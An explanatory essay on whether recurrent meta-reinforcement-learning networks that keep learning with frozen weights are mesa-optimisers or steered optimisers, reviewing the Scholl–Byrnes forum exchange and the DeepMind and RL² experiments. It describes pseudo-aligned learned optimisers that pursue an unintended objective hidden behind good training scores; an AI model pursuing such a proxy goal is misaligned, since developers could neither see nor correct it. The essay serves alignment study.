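# When a learned inner learner keeps adapting after outer reward stops: mesa-optimiser or steered subsystem?

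## The question and the exchange it came from

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. One problem it studies is that a neural network trained to do well at a task may end up pursuing an objective nobody chose, which matches the developer's during training but may differ from it afterwards. Alignment researchers call a network a mesa-optimiser if it searches for whatever scores well on such an objective.

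When the term "mesa-optimiser" appeared in 2019, it mostly described systems that people predicted would exist in future. In August 2020 Adam Scholl argued on an online forum for alignment research that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed to have made one already. Its researchers had networks that kept learning new tasks after training had stopped changing their weights. Steven Byrnes, who writes about alignment and the brain, preferred to say that an outside signal steers the learner as it runs. Others saw the networks only as programs responding to what they observe.

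### Reward, policy and frozen weights

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in some environment, observes what happens, and gets a number, the reward, that grades how well it is doing. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a cycle. The agent keeps an internal state $z_t$, its running record at time $t$. A rule known as the policy, written $\pi$, turns that state into an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The environment sends back an observation, and the agent works out its next internal state from the old one, the action and the observation. The aim is a policy that makes the expected total of rewards as large as possible:

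$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting situation, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes.

Textbooks differ on where reward comes from. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the environment supplies the reward at every step, and the reward "defines the goal of the agent". In Murphy's diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal it already holds. An engineer can usually work with either picture, but the choice matters more in the dispute between Scholl and Byrnes, much of which concerns whether the goal lies in the signal or in the system that receives it.

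In a neural network, the policy is a very large formula and the weights are its adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The activations are the numbers the network computes in turning an input into an action, and they change from step to step whether or not the network is being trained. In a recurrent network, some activations feed back in at the next step, so they can carry information about what has happened so far. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) built a learning system that uses this difference between weights and activations. The weights encode a learning algorithm, which the network acquires slowly through training, and the activations store that algorithm's progress on the current task.

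In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network in episodes. At the start of each episode, they drew a new task from a family of similar ones and reset the network's activations. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward. They then tested the network on new tasks with the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, set to zero. This freezes only the weights, so the network still takes in observations, computes activations and acts.

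A policy can produce changing behaviour even when its weights are frozen. For example, "Try both slot machines ten times, then stay with the one that has paid more" is a fixed rule, but someone who follows it may act differently on the fiftieth pull than on the fifth, and differently again in another casino. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the current observation $o_t$ and the context $C_t$, which holds evidence from past interaction. Ordinary reinforcement learning can update the weights $\theta$ after new experience. When the weights are frozen, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$, and any adaptation has to come through $C_t$. Run and Ding add that reacting to the context does not count as learning unless the context carries evidence from which the system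 can improve its later choices. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual sign of this learning as performance on an unfamiliar task that improves as the context gets longer.

There can be two learners. The outer learner is the training process that changes the weights to raise reward. The inner learner is whatever inside the trained system improves the system's behaviour from experience, whether or not the weights change. An inner learner may or may not have an objective.

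### Mesa-optimisers and steered optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training algorithms qualify because they search through possible weights, and planning programs qualify because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search, and the optimising was done by the person who designed it.

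On this definition, whether something is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. Evan Hubinger gave a reason for this choice on the podcast AXRP (2021). The group wanted to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimiser, which is hard to answer without knowing what an optimiser looks like inside.

A base optimiser searches through algorithms and picks among them according to its base objective. In reinforcement learning, that objective is generally the expected total reward. Sometimes the algorithm it finds is itself an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", as a counterpart to "meta". A mesa-optimiser ranks its own options according to its mesa-objective. This is whatever objective training happened to find that gave good results on the training tasks, not one that a programmer wrote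 down. Many trained networks do no searching, so they have no mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" applies to the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a subsystem or a little agent inside it.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers wanted. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score the same in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second agent will competently head for a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned. They also use the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their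 genes but produced people who plan for many other goals, including having no children.

Why would training produce an optimiser when nobody asked for one? The 2019 paper offers a toy model. Say the base optimiser has a total amount $P$ of optimisation to spend, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Getting a learned algorithm that can do $x$ bits of optimising for itself costs $f(x)$. The base optimiser spreads the remainder over $N$ different kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy, so each kind receives

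$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks, and it becomes better for the learned algorithm to do more of the work itself. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the simplifications are questionable. They also expected memory to help, since a network that can store intermediate results can compute for longer. The DeepMind set-up has both varied tasks and memory, and Hubinger and colleagues named the 2016 work of Wang's group and Duan's group as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimisers. They attributed the claim that those networks ran their own learning procedures to the researchers who had made it, rather than asserting it themselves.

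*Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) defines a steered optimiser as a learning and planning algorithm that programmers write rather than find through training. It runs for one very long episode while a second system monitors it and sends it rewards or other signals, and it forms its goals from those signals as it runs. In Byrnes's account, a person who tries a new food and finds it delicious similarly acquires the goal of eating it again.

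### August 2020

Scholl's post summarised an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, and a paper that Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) had published with Botvinick and others in *Nature Neuroscience*. The group had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks. The network learned to run its own reinforcement learning procedure in its activations, and the procedure kept working when the weights were fixed. According to Scholl, nobody had set out to build this procedure, and memory, training by reward and a series of similar tasks seemed to be enough to produce it. The paper also proposed that brains work this way, with the chemical messenger dopamine training the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to operate as a learning system in its own right.

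Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimisers. Scholl was alarmed, but also puzzled that people don't constantly suffer catastrophic failures of inner alignment if their brains normally contain mesa-optimisers. At least one reader shared the alarm. This reader was astonished that learning could continue after the weights had frozen and concluded that mesa-optimisation must be likely and hard to avoid, but became less sure after seeing a reply from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who, like Hubinger, disputed Scholl's reading.

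Byrnes was not very impressed by the DeepMind paper. He did not think "mesa-optimiser" was a good description of the brain at the level where one part trains another, and preferred "steered optimiser" there. He had no such objection to "mesa-optimiser" one level up, where evolution is the search process and the whole brain is its result.

Scholl tried to pin down the difference. As Scholl understood it, the inner layer of a steered optimiser keeps receiving reward from the outer layer, which heavily restricts the kinds of algorithm that can arise inside. But one of the things that most interested Scholl in DeepMind's work was that the inner layer kept learning after the outer layer's reward signal stopped. Scholl found it plausible that dopamine supervises the prefrontal cortex to some extent, but was unsure how much of the activity there it supervises, and whether that includes, say, most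 of the concepts in a writer's head halfway through a paragraph.

Byrnes agreed that continual reward was part of the distinction. He also doubted that an optimiser good enough to compete with purpose-built ones would develop without anyone programming it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, searches a tree of possible moves because its programmers wrote the search, not because a generic network discovered it. He conceded that very few thoughts ever receive feedback from outside the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that he takes to be the steered part. A hermit writing a book might pursue clever turns of phrase for years without receiving any. Byrnes still held that every such goal traces back to something the rest of the brain had rewarded.

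The distinction matters because it affects how much control developers have over a system's goals. If the system is a mesa-optimiser, its objective is whatever training left in it. Good training scores do not reveal that objective, and once the weights are frozen, developers are no longer using the one process that shaped it. If the system is a steered optimiser, its goals depend on signals that someone can still adjust. This is only somewhat reassuring, since *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* acknowledges that by default the designers would not know its actual goals at any given time either.

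These were comments under a forum post, and Byrnes cheerfully admitted that he had probably never read the DeepMind paper very carefully. Scholl's remark about reward ceasing works as an objection to the steered description, but Scholl did not spell out the reasoning. The following four steps are a reconstruction of it, and nobody in the exchange put them in this form:

1. The inner learner goes on learning after outer reward stops.
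2. So outer reward is not driving that learning.
3. So something inside the system supplies an objective.
4. So the system is a mesa-optimiser and not a steered one.

A reader of the literature in 2020 might easily have reasoned this way. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report that their network learned new problems with its weights fixed, which Scholl restated as learning without the outer reward signal. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also infer that the algorithm that tuned the weights cannot explain learning at test, and they credit the activations instead. This is close to saying that the outer learner is no longer responsible for the learning. The move to an internal objective has a precedent in Hubinger and colleagues, who hold that a trained system's output no longer depends on the base objective once training is over, and that a mesa-optimiser's output depends on its mesa-objective instead. The conclusion's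 contrast between mesa-optimisers and steered optimisers is the one Scholl put to Byrnes, in which a steered optimiser is a system whose outer layer keeps sending it reward.

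## How a network trained on reward comes to learn with frozen weights

The case for a mesa-optimiser starts from the observation that the network kept improving at new problems after its weights were frozen. Researchers get this result through meta-reinforcement learning, in which they use reward to train a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one.

Both of the groups that published the method in 2016 wanted an inner learner and arranged the training to get one. Scholl wrote that nobody had set out to build it, which is true only in the sense that nobody programmed it. Duan and colleagues proposed training a recurrent network to be a fast learning algorithm instead of designing one by hand, and Wang and colleagues describe much the same aim. The idea of learning with fixed weights was not new. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 conference paper by Cotter and Conwell,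 "Fixed-weight networks can learn", and a 2001 method from Sepp Hochreiter's group in which a recurrent network received, at each step, the correct answer for the previous step. The 2016 methods used rewards in place of correct answers.

### The procedure, step by step

A two-armed bandit makes a convenient example. It is a slot machine with two levers, each of which pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. The player does not know the probabilities. Training goes like this:

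1. The researchers draw a task from a family of tasks. For a bandit, this means drawing two payout probabilities, which hold for the whole episode and which the network never sees. They also reset the network's activations.
2. At each time step, the network takes in the current observation, its own last action and the reward that followed, and combines them with its previous activations.
3. From the new activations, the network computes a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come. The program draws an action from those probabilities, and the environment pays out.
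4. After a stretch of such steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Sooner or later the episode ends, and the next one starts with a new task.
5. After thousands of episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and repeat steps 1 to 3 on new tasks.

In symbols, step 2 is

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),$$

where $h_t$ stands for the activations at time $t$, $o_t$ for the observation, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ for the last action and reward, and $\theta$ for the weights. The action probabilities are $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$ and the estimate of future reward is $V_\theta(h_t)$.

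For step 4, both of the DeepMind papers use an actor-critic method. The "actor" is the part of the output that chooses actions and the "critic" is the estimate $V_\theta$. Wang and Kurth-Nelson give the details. The algorithm first works out how much better things went than the critic predicted:

$$\delta_t = R_t - V_\theta(h_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V_\theta(h_{t+k}).$$

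$R_t$ adds up the next $k$ rewards and uses the critic's estimate for everything after that. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights then move by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[\delta_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \beta_v\, \delta_t \nabla_\theta V_\theta(h_t) + \beta_e \nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta_v$ and $\beta_e$ are constants. If an action turned out better than expected, $\delta_t$ is positive and the first term makes that action more likely the next time the activations look like $h_t$. The second term corrects the critic. The third raises $H$, the randomness of the policy, so that the network doesn't settle on one habit too early. The algorithm also traces the effect of each weight back through earlier time steps, so it can change what the network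 stored ten pulls ago as well as what it does now.

The storing happens in long short-term memory (LSTM) units. Each unit carries a value $c_t$ from step to step:

$$c_t = k_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is new material computed from the current inputs, and $k_t$ and $i_t$ are gates between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep and how much of $u_t$ to add. The weights fix the rule for setting the gates, and the stored values depend on what has happened in the task.

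| Quantity | During training | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $\theta$ | Change after each stretch of steps | Fixed |
| Activations $h_t$ | Change at every step; reset for a new task | Change at every step; reset for a new task |
| Action probabilities | Change with both $\theta$ and $h_t$ | Change with $h_t$ only |
| Reward as an input, $r_{t-1}$ | Arrives at every step | Arrives at every step |
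| Reward as a training signal, through $\delta_t$ | Changes the weights | Has no effect on the weights |

Reward therefore affects the network both through weight updates and as an input, and freezing the weights stops only the first. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input and left the other inputs unchanged, performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks.

They describe the inner procedure as "independent from and potentially very different from" the algorithm that trained the weights. This independence is limited, because although the inner procedure runs without further weight changes, the outer learner set all the weights it uses. The inner learner is also not a separate part of the network. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, separates the method into an inner and an outer stage only "theoretically", since one recurrent network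 represents the whole policy.

Duan and colleagues built a version with a different memory unit and a different training algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. They also let the network play several episodes of the same task in a row and kept its activations from one episode to the next. An inner learner still emerged, so the result doesn't depend on DeepMind's particular setup.

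### What the frozen networks could do

In their basic bandit experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 LSTM units on 20,000 bandits of 100 pulls each, drawing each lever's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1. They then tested it on 300 new bandits with the learning rate set to zero. They measured regret, the expected reward that a player loses by pulling the worse lever. The network had less regret than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each lever from its current beliefs and pulls the lever with the higher draw, while UCB adds a bonus to levers it has tried less. The network did worse than Gittins indices, which are optimal for independent levers when future rewards are discounted. The researchers picked the best 5 of 100 training configurations on half of the test episodes and scored them on the other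 half, so these results show how the method performs when well tuned rather than how it usually performs.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson use the same experiment to introduce their theory of the brain. In their plots of single episodes, the network tries both levers and gradually settles on the better one. It takes longer to settle when the reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 than when they are 0.25 and 0.75, as a sensible player would.

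Wang and colleagues trained other networks on bandits that shared some structure. The two reward probabilities always summed to one, so pulling either lever gave information about both. On these bandits, the networks did about as well as Gittins indices.

Another experiment had eleven levers and allowed only five pulls. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good lever, so a reward of 0.2 meant lever two. A player who tries the first ten levers one by one until finding the good one earns 11 on average. A player who starts with the eleventh lever gives up some reward on the first pull, then collects 5 four times, for an average of 20.55. The trained network started with the eleventh lever. Thompson sampling and UCB did not, since neither can use a link between levers.

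The 2018 paper by Wang and Kurth-Nelson contains six simulations. Five are relevant to how the inner learner works, and in the sixth the researchers altered the dopamine-like signal the network received. They froze the weights for every test.

In the first simulation, a target became more likely to give a reward the longer the network went without choosing it. The network spread its choices roughly in proportion to the reward each target yielded, as monkeys do on the same task. Its individual units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice, like cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

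The second simulation concerns learning rates. The payout probabilities of two levers held steady for 100 trials and then swapped every 25 trials, or the other way round. When payouts are steady, a good learner should change its estimates slowly, because a single surprising result is probably luck. When they keep swapping, it should change them fast. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained the network for 40,000 episodes with an outer learning rate of 0.00005. To measure the inner learning rate, they fitted a simple rule to the frozen network's choices,

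$$\hat{v} \leftarrow \hat{v} + \alpha_{\text{in}}(r - \hat{v}),$$

in which the estimated value $\hat{v}$ of a lever moves a fraction $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ of the way towards the latest reward. The fitted rate was higher in the volatile stretches, as it is for people who do the same task. About 37% of the network's units, or some 18 of 48, followed the volatility.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson stress that the inner learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the outer rate scales a change in weights, while the inner rate scales a change in an estimate of reward. The stronger evidence is that the inner rate rose and fell within an episode while the weights stayed fixed, which no setting of the outer rate could have caused.

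In the third simulation, only one of two targets gave a reward, and the targets occasionally switched roles without warning. After the network saw one target's reward change, it also changed its prediction for the other, before it had any new experience of that target. Dopamine cells in monkeys respond in a similar way. The standard theory of dopamine does not easily explain this, because it ties a target's value to rewards the animal has received from that target.

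The fourth simulation, the two-step task, is the most relevant to whether the inner learner plans. The player first chooses left or right. Left leads to room A 80% of the time and to room B otherwise, and right does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial. Suppose the player goes left, happens to land in room B, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which only strengthens actions that led to reward, will tend to go left again. A model-based learner, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, will go right, because right is more likely to lead to room B.

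The outer learner was model-free, but the frozen network behaved like a model-based one. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a planning algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$). They had practically no match with those of a model-free algorithm once the researchers removed the overlap between the two algorithms' predictions.

After a similar result in 2016, Wang and colleagues suspected that the network had not looked ahead. They pointed out that a model-free system can make the same choices if it represents the situation in the right way. The 2018 paper adds an analysis of how choices depend on the last five trials, which counts against one model-free explanation. But the chances of reaching each room never changed between episodes. Training could have stored "if room B is giving rewards, go right" in the weights, so the network would only have to track which room is giving rewards. This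 would be model-based behaviour without search, and Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser by its search.

The fifth simulation copies an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after six trials. Experienced monkeys guessed on the first trial with each new pair and were right from then on. Wang and Kurth-Nelson used pairs of photographs on a simulated screen and trained 50 copies of the network. Only 14 reached top performance. Given photographs they had never seen, those 14 also guessed once and then chose correctly every time. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also trained the same kind of network on a version in which the unrewarded picture changed on every trial. It performed just as well, so this kind of learning does not depend on remembering which picture to avoid.

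One-trial learning with frozen weights is impressive, but the failure of the other 36 copies matters as much. Much of the difficulty was in getting started, because the network also had to learn to see the pictures and keep facing the screen. Still, the same network, tasks and rewards produced this inner learner in only about a quarter of attempts. Such training may commonly produce an inner learner, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on a hard task.

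Duan and colleagues got similarly mixed results. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, their network's average reward was 83.5, slightly more than Gittins indices (82.8) and UCB (82.4). With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, compared with 463.7 for Gittins. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's performance, so the network could implement a better algorithm than the one reward training had found. In small mazes with a hidden target, the network needed an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target the first time and 39.1 the second time, which means it was using information from its first search. Occasionally it failed to retain the target's location and explored again.

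### Why training produces a learner

The update rule only makes actions more likely when they bring more reward than expected. It has no explicit objective to learn, but it produces a learner because the network is not given the identity of its current task.

Take the easiest of the bandits that Wang and colleagues used, in which one lever pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and chance decides which is which. A policy that ignores its own history earns 0.5 per pull on average, whatever it does. Now consider a policy that stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss. It still earns 0.5 on the first pull. But after that pull it has the better lever with probability 0.9, so the second pull earns

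$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Any change to the weights that makes the second action depend on the first reward in this way will raise the training score, so the outer learner selects for such changes. Over thousands of bandits, this produces weights that make the network store outcomes and act on them.

This pressure would disappear if the network received the two payout probabilities as an input, because it could pull the better lever straight away without remembering anything. It would also disappear if every episode used the same bandit, because training could then store the answer in the weights. When the probabilities are hidden and vary between episodes, neither shortcut is available, and the agent is, as Duan and colleagues put it, "forced to integrate all the information it has received".

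More generally, for a history $\mathcal{H}_t$ of observations, actions and rewards, the best action is the one that maximises

$$\sum_m P(m \mid \mathcal{H}_t)\; \mathbb{E}[\text{future reward} \mid m, \mathcal{H}_t, a].$$

History matters because it changes $P(m \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$, the probability of being in task $m$. Duan and colleagues point out that this turns learning into a known kind of problem, acting well when part of the situation is hidden, which they trace back to control theory in 1960. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) tested this view on several small examples. The results suggest that the activations serve as a belief state, a summary of what the agent has reason to think about the hidden part. On this view, "learning" in the frozen network and "reacting to observations" in an ordinary policy describe the same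 process.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that an inner learner may emerge even when developers avoid training on a series of separate tasks. An agent with limited memory that receives one endless stream of data must eventually return to a memory state it has been in before. Each return works like the start of a new episode, and the stretches in between work like different tasks. Training on the stream can then produce an inner learner, and developers cannot easily control what it learns to do. This argument is theoretical, and the paper offers no experiment to support it.

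### The best possible learner

To judge how good an inner learner is, we need to know what the best possible learner would do. For simple bandits, we can calculate this with Bayesian statistics.

Suppose that each lever's payout probability could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A Bayesian player keeps two numbers for each lever, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both starting at 1. Each reward adds 1 to $\alpha$, each failure adds 1 to $\beta$, and the expected payout is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After 3 rewards in 4 pulls on the left and 1 reward in 4 pulls on the right, the expected payouts are

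$$\text{left: } \frac{1+3}{2+4} = \frac{4}{6}, \qquad \text{right: } \frac{1+1}{2+4} = \frac{2}{6}.$$

The observed rates were 3/4 and 1/4. The estimates are closer to one half because four pulls are not much evidence. If the next pull on the left fails, the left estimate falls to 4/7. The problem requires no learning beyond updating these four numbers, and the order of the rewards doesn't matter.

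Choosing well takes more than picking the higher estimate, since a pull also brings information. Write $b$ for the player's current counts and $b'$ for the counts after the next result. The value of pulling lever $a$ is then

$$Q(a \mid b) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid a, b)\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid b')\right].$$

In a small example without discounting, a player has two pulls left. The left lever is known to pay with probability 0.55, and nobody has tried the right one, so its expected payout is 0.5. Pulling left twice earns 1.10 on average. Pulling right first earns 0.5 on average. If that pull wins, the estimate for the right lever rises to 2/3 and the player stays there; if it loses, the player goes back to the left. The expected total is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2/3 + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108$. Trying the lever that looks worse is therefore slightly better, and the advantage grows with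 more pulls remaining. Meta-reinforcement learning rewards this kind of exploration without anyone having to define it, because the training objective is the total reward over the episode.

Ortega and colleagues use coin tosses to explain how a network can arrive at Bayesian estimates without being given Bayes' rule. In each training episode, a program draws a coin with a random bias, and the network has to predict the next toss. Coins biased towards heads are more common among episodes that begin heads, tails, heads than among episodes in general, because they are more likely to produce that start. The next toss in these episodes comes up heads 3/5 of the time, which is the Bayesian answer, $(2+1)/(3+2)$. A network that learns how often heads follows each history will therefore give Bayesian predictions.

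Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM units on this task and plotted its activations. The points formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with one position for each combination of heads and tails. But the argument requires that the network can represent the best solution and that training finds it, and they call the second condition "a very strong assumption".

### How close trained networks come

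Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, all with episodes of 20 steps. They trained ten networks on each task. The trained networks made almost exactly the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal agent and earned almost exactly the same reward. Networks that started from different random weights all ended up behaving in about the same way.

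This is slightly at odds with the earlier result of Wang and colleagues, whose network fell short of Gittins indices on the same kind of bandit. The results probably differ because Mikulik and colleagues gave their networks an easier task and far more training. Their episodes were a fifth as long, their bandit networks had 256 memory units instead of 48, and they trained for 100 million steps, compared with 2 million pulls for the earlier network. If that is right, a near-perfect inner learner for a 20-pull bandit is possible but takes a lot of compute to train.

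Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks work the same way inside as the Bayesian agent. They trained one small translator to turn the network's activations into the agent's counts and another to do the reverse, then checked whether each system still gave the right output from the translated state. Translating activations into counts worked well, but translating counts into activations often did not. They suspect that the network keeps more information than it needs. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states.

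Translators often recovered the counts about as accurately from untrained networks with random weights as from trained ones. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after each different history, and a translator can work out the counts from that state. So finding a quantity in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The same doubt applies to the 37% of units that followed volatility. In both cases the stronger evidence is that the network's outputs were right.

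Later work keeps the theory but states its conditions more carefully. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two for reinforcement learning, that the network is expressive enough and that training finds the global optimum. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives nearly the same two for networks that predict sequences. The second condition seems to be the one that fails in practice. Duan and colleagues' 50-lever network could represent a better strategy, as the imitation experiment proved, but training on reward did not find it. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) also suggests that training on reward alone can miss better solutions. Adding a second training signal, for predicting future observations, gave networks clearer belief states and improved their exploration and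 generalisation.

Bayes-optimal agents are also optimal only in a limited sense. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) observes that they maximise only average reward, so they are indifferent between a safe payout and a gamble with the same average. In unfamiliar situations, they act as if they knew how uncertain they should be. Both behaviours come from the training set-up, and the paper describes changes to it that produce agents sensitive to risk and to their own ignorance.

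A Bayes-optimal learner is optimal only for the family of tasks it trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on levers whose reward probabilities summed to one and then tested them on independent levers, the networks performed worse. This could be because such a network treats every win on the left lever as evidence that the right one pays less often. If the levers pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, it may win a few times on the 0.8 lever and never try the other. Its activations will keep updating after every pull, but the mistaken assumption is in the weights, which no longer change.

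## What can stop when reward stops

In the experiments, reward has three roles, and freezing the weights ends only one of them. The argument from continued learning to a mesa-optimiser relies on treating outer reward as a single thing that is either on or off. It starts with the claim that outer reward is not driving the inner learner's learning, because that learning continues after outer reward stops.

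### One number in three roles

Suppose a lever yields 1 during training. This 1 is the environmental payoff, which is what the task yields whether or not the network receives any sign of it. It is also a training reward, because the training algorithm uses it to calculate how much better things went than expected and adjusts the weights. At the next time step, the 1 enters the network along with its other observations as a reward input, which can change the activations.

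During ordinary training the three numbers are always equal, so researchers write $r_t$ for all of them. But a researcher can separate them by setting the learning rate to zero while leaving the input connected, or by cutting the input while the lever still delivers reward.

Scholl's statement that the outer layer's reward signal had ceased was true only of the training reward. The network still received reward as an input, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory requires the inputs to contain information about recent rewards. They say this information need not be a number and could be any signal that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice.

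A network can also learn from rewards in its context even if no reward was ever used to adjust its weights. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the best action in each situation. Its context held a record of an exploratory walk through a small grid or a branching maze, including any rewards along the way. They then froze the weights and tested the network in new environments with unfamiliar sensory inputs. In the grids, it did almost as well as possible once the record contained a single reward. It often found a shorter path than the one in the record.

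| Experiment | Training reward | Reward input | Environmental payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kurth-Nelson, training | On | On | On |
| Wang and Kurth-Nelson, tests in simulations 1–5 | Off | On | On |
| Wang and Kurth-Nelson, tests in simulation 6 | Off | On, but altered | On |
| Wang and colleagues, tests without the reward input | Off | Off | On |
| Fang and Rajan, tests | Off (never on) | On, in the recorded walk | On |

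The first step of the argument is therefore true if "outer reward" means training reward. The second step then follows only in the sense that weight updates are not driving the learning. The reward input may still be driving it. One way to find out is to alter that input while holding the weights fixed, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson did in their sixth simulation.

### Altering the signal with the weights frozen

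The simulation copies an experiment on rats. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an outcome is better than expected and fall quiet when it is worse, so their activity works as a reward prediction error. In *Overriding phasic dopamine signals redirects action selection during risk/reward decision making* (Stopper, Tse and colleagues, 2014), rats chose between a small, certain reward and a larger, risky one. As one of these rewards arrived, the researchers stimulated a brain area that suppresses dopamine bursts, and the rats shifted towards the other option. When the researchers instead stimulated dopamine activity after a risky choice had gone unrewarded, the rats chose the risky option more often.

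According to the standard theory, dopamine has this effect by changing the strength of connections between neurons. Wang and Kurth-Nelson asked whether the same shifts could happen if every connection stayed fixed.

In their version, a safe lever always gave a reward of 1. A risky lever gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125, fixed for the whole episode. The risky lever averaged 2 per pull in some episodes and 0.5 in others, and the network had to infer which. It had to pull each lever five times before making 20 free choices. The levers could swap places between episodes.

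For this simulation, the researchers gave the actor and the critic a separate recurrent network of 48 units each. The critic received the last reward as usual, but the actor received the prediction error in its place. They trained the pair for about 67,000 episodes with accurate prediction errors, froze the weights, and ran 1,333 test episodes under four conditions:

| Condition | Change to the actor's input | Rat experiment it imitates |
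|---|---|---|
| Control | None | No stimulation |
| Block risky wins | Subtract 4 after each win on the risky lever | Suppressing the burst after a large reward |
| Block safe rewards | Subtract 1 after each pull of the safe lever | Suppressing the burst after a small reward |
| Block risky losses | Add 1 after each loss on the risky lever | Stimulating dopamine after no reward |

Subtracting 4 after a win of 4 cancels the reward's contribution to the prediction error, so the signal resembles the one that follows a loss. Adding 1 after a loss makes the signal resemble the one that follows a payout of 1.

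The network's choices shifted as the rats' had. Blocking the risky wins made it choose the risky lever less often, and blocking the safe rewards or the risky losses made it choose that lever more often. The levers gave the same rewards as in the control condition, and no weights changed. Only the signal the actor received differed, so that signal must have caused the shift.

This is good evidence that the frozen network was still learning from a reward signal. Someone who controlled that signal could have steered the network's choices without access to its weights. This weakens Scholl's objection to the steered description, because a reward signal from outside the actor continued throughout and strongly affected what the actor learned.

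The input works as a reward only because training gave it that role. If the researchers had reversed its sign throughout training, the network would presumably have learned to return to levers followed by low numbers. Someone who sees the network as a policy responding to observations can therefore accept the whole result and treat the prediction error as one more observation. Simulation 6 counts against the claim that the learning had become independent of reward, but it does not show that the network wants a high number on that input.

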